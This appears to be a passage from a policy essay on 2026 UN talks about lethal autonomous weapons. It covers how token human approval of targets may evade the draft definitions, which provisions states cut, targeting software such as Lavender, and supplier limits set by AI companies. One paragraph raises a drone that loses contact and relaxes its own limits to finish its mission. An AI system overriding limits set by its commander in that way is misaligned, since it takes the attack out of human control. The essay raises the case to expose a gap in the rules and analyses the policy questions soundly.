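A token approval of each target would probably be enough to take a weapon outside the draft. Suppose a program finds a man and proposes him as a target, a reviewer clicks "approve" after five seconds, and a drone then attacks. The click is an intervention, and the draft does not require an intervention to be informed or meaningful. The reviewer intervened only in engaging the target, after the program had identified and selected it, but a weapon probably counts as autonomous only if it does all three tasks without a person. If doing any one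 of them without a person were enough, many ordinary homing missiles would count too.

The draft would require states to limit the duration of an autonomous weapon's mission and to reduce automation bias among its users. A state could avoid those requirements by adding a reviewer who approves everything, although automation bias is most likely in that arrangement. The law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify, would still apply.

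The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 changes the definition to cover weapons "capable of" doing the three tasks "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The new wording still does not say how good an intervention must be, but its emphasis on capability may close part of the loophole. The Kargu-2, whose maker once advertised autonomous and manual modes, would probably count as an autonomous weapon even while a person was choosing its targets. The same could be true of any system in which approval is a setting that someone can switch off. The definition would still not cover a crewed aircraft attacking a target that Lavender had identified.

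Another change may widen the definition. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be functionally integrated, while the adopted report refers to components "operating together". Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program analyses it and a weapon attacks. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, targeting software connected to a drone that can fire by itself might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need legal review as such.

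### What the group kept and cut

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to use testing, training and clear displays to ensure that operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. It did not address how long a person needs to judge a target. It also allowed a state to rely on a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself, in place of the ability to stop it.

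The draft's term "context-appropriate" left room for control before the attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked for one consultation whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier. Ekelhof disagrees with Bode and Watts on this same question of life-cycle control, and both sides could accept the draft's wording.

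In the last week, several governments asked for cuts. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) compared the adopted report with the June 2026 draft and found these differences, among others.

| Subject | June 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| People's role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits their use | Removed |
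| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict | States should not make or acquire them | Removed |
| Changes to a weapon's target or mission while it operates | Only with a human's action or approval | Removed |
| Number of attacks a weapon makes by itself | Lists this among the limits to set | Removed |
| Operation of the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Removed |

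Delegations argued at length about the seemingly trivial change in the first row. Pakistan had distinguished human judgement from human control in 2025. Human judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the power to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack. A good rule needs both, because a reviewer whose "reject" button is disconnected cannot act on even excellent judgement, and a reviewer who uses a working button without reading the files has some power over the attack but contributes no judgement.

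Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, urged states to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Portugal and Pakistan warned that a machine might otherwise exercise the control by itself. In March, the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

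The warning may be somewhat exaggerated, since the group also wanted a responsible chain of command, which would consist of people. But the adopted wording would make it easier than the old wording for a government to count an automatic cut-off as control.

The removal of the rule on mission changes could matter more in practice, because the text no longer covers a drone that loses contact with its commander and relaxes its own limits to finish the mission. Even if the commander used good judgement in setting those limits, that judgement no longer controls the attack once the drone relaxes them.

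Governments gave reasons for some of the cuts. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available, but does not require that a weapon's effects be foreseeable before it is used. The United States considered the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text without objection and reflected existing law. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so the deletion does not make such attacks lawful, but it removes a shared statement of what that prohibition means for autonomous weapons.

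Part of the dispute about predictability concerned absolute predictability, which nobody had proposed. Turkey objected that this was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that it wanted only predictable systems, not absolutely predictable ones. The deleted terms also had practical uses. An operator needs some predictability to decide when to trust a weapon, and investigators need traceability to find out afterwards what the machine did and what the operator saw.

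The measures against automation bias were still in the draft on 3 September, the day before adoption. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records Peru's delegate welcoming them. They were already weak in December, when states were asked only to prevent and mitigate the bias "as much as possible". A state might satisfy that with a short warning in a training manual. A requirement to test reviewers with planted errors would show whether they catch any.

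The 3 September draft also included the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this would turn a legal duty into a matter of operational preference. The existing legal duty to verify targets also uses the word "feasible", but it requires "everything feasible". Without "everything", the phrase is easier to read as permission to do less.

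### What governments decided in November

The expert group could only make recommendations to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the September text, but they wanted different things from it.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW expert group's earlier drafts, 66 of them parties to the CCW. A year earlier, Brazil had made a similar statement on behalf of 42 countries (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The cuts disappointed many of these states, but Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

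The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A warship remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while carrying soldiers in the morning could be full of commuters by the afternoon.

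These two rules would be easier to apply than a standard for human judgement, because an inspector can examine a weapon's target profile without knowing what its operator was thinking. They also match the cases where advance limits work best. But they would apply only to autonomous weapons, and a state could still argue that a reviewer's approval means its system is not autonomous.

Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. The United States also prefers existing law and objects to a fixed standard. It resists the word "control", which Russia accepts, but both positions leave each government to judge its own arrangements.

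On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Treaty supporters now have a deadline, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block the result. For now, no treaty sets a specific standard for human control over autonomous weapons.

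### Software that only recommends targets

A treaty on autonomous weapons might do little about Maven or Lavender, because people formally decide on the strikes. The organization Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", called in 2026 for a halt to AI decision support in targeting. A halt would avoid having to define a good review, but it could also stop uses that protect civilians, such as searching recent images for a playground. Halting only the programs that propose people as targets would preserve those uses while stopping the most troubling ones.

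Existing international commitments are mostly voluntary. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It calls for training people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits, make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. As written, this is a better standard for people who review targets than simply requiring human approval. But the declaration is not binding and sets no test that a reviewer has to pass.

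Civilian law goes further. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An official who uses software to assess asylum claims may therefore have a legal right to better oversight tools than an officer who uses similar software to select bombing targets.

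The duty to verify targets applies to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The legal requirement to review new weapons and methods of warfare also applies to both, if a government accepts that targeting software is part of a weapon or method of warfare. A review of Lavender could have examined how often officers caught its mistakes in 20 seconds. Parties to Additional Protocol I must conduct such reviews, but they do not have to publish them.

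### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to the Lieber Institute post, the Pentagon resisted these additional restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that refers to existing policy requirements for human control.

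The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight. A supplier may still decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, especially if it knows how often the product fails. That knowledge is a good reason for a limit based on reliability, but not for letting the company choose a country's military strategy.

Anthropic's limit on weapons required a human to remain in the decision but did not require careful review. Its model Claude reportedly suggested targets in the Iran war, and this use could comply with the limit as long as people approved the strikes, however briefly they looked. OpenAI's agreement has a similar weakness if "human control" means only what US policy already requires, because that policy sets no minimum level of control.

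A supplier could write a stricter contract, such as one that allows a model to propose targets only if reviewers have at least ten minutes for each one and catch a set share of planted errors. To enforce it, the supplier would need records that an armed force may refuse to share from a classified network. The armed force can also change suppliers. Contract limits may delay a practice or draw attention to it, but a law that applied to every supplier would be much harder to avoid.

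### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode thinks that people who look only at laws and official policies miss much of how standards develop. According to Bode, each new air defence system with an automatic mode and each uneventful deployment made the operator's limited role seem normal, although no government ever announced that a few seconds to veto an attack was enough. Diplomats then treated the existing systems as acceptable and worried mainly about future ones.

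The UN talks provide some evidence that existing practice affects what people are willing to call adequate control. The December draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" from the definition. Horowitz and Scharre's objection to definitions that exclude uncontroversial weapons has a similar effect.

But a long-standing practice can also arise because nobody sees an alternative, as when the United States developed the Phalanx out of necessity. If armed forces tolerate weak control only when they have to, they should restore stronger control when there is more time, and sometimes they have. The US Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode, and the Air Force restricted the batteries after the 2003 shootdowns. The Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified so that a person could pick the target in Afghanistan.

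The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. It requires senior review for other autonomous weapons but exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks. The Pentagon thus officially accepts limited control, but ties it to a particular necessity.

Other evidence supports Bode. In 2003 Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode although Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The reviews of Lavender's targets were short even though the targets were people at home, most of whom were not about to attack anyone. One officer explained that a junior militant did not merit the manpower, but saving manpower would justify weak review of almost any unimportant target.

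However, Lavender does not prove that air defence lowered the standard. None of +972's sources reported that the army had copied its review procedure from missile crews, and pressure for more targets is a simpler explanation. The public reaction is also evidence that such brief reviews are not generally accepted, since journalists treated the 20-second reviews as a scandal and the IDF insisted that its rules required much more.

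Silence from other governments is also weak evidence that they accept a practice, because they may not know about it. Armed forces rarely publish how long their operators have to decide. A practice can create a customary rule of international law only if states accept it as law. Bode's claim is about what people come to regard as appropriate, which can change without any new legal rule.

In practice, many governments accept a limited human role in shooting down incoming missiles, but far fewer accept it in attacks on people. The danger is that governments will keep using the missile exception when the reason for it no longer applies. A rule could guard against this by allowing automatic fire only while an attack is too fast for a person to judge each target, and by requiring commanders to switch it off once a person can.
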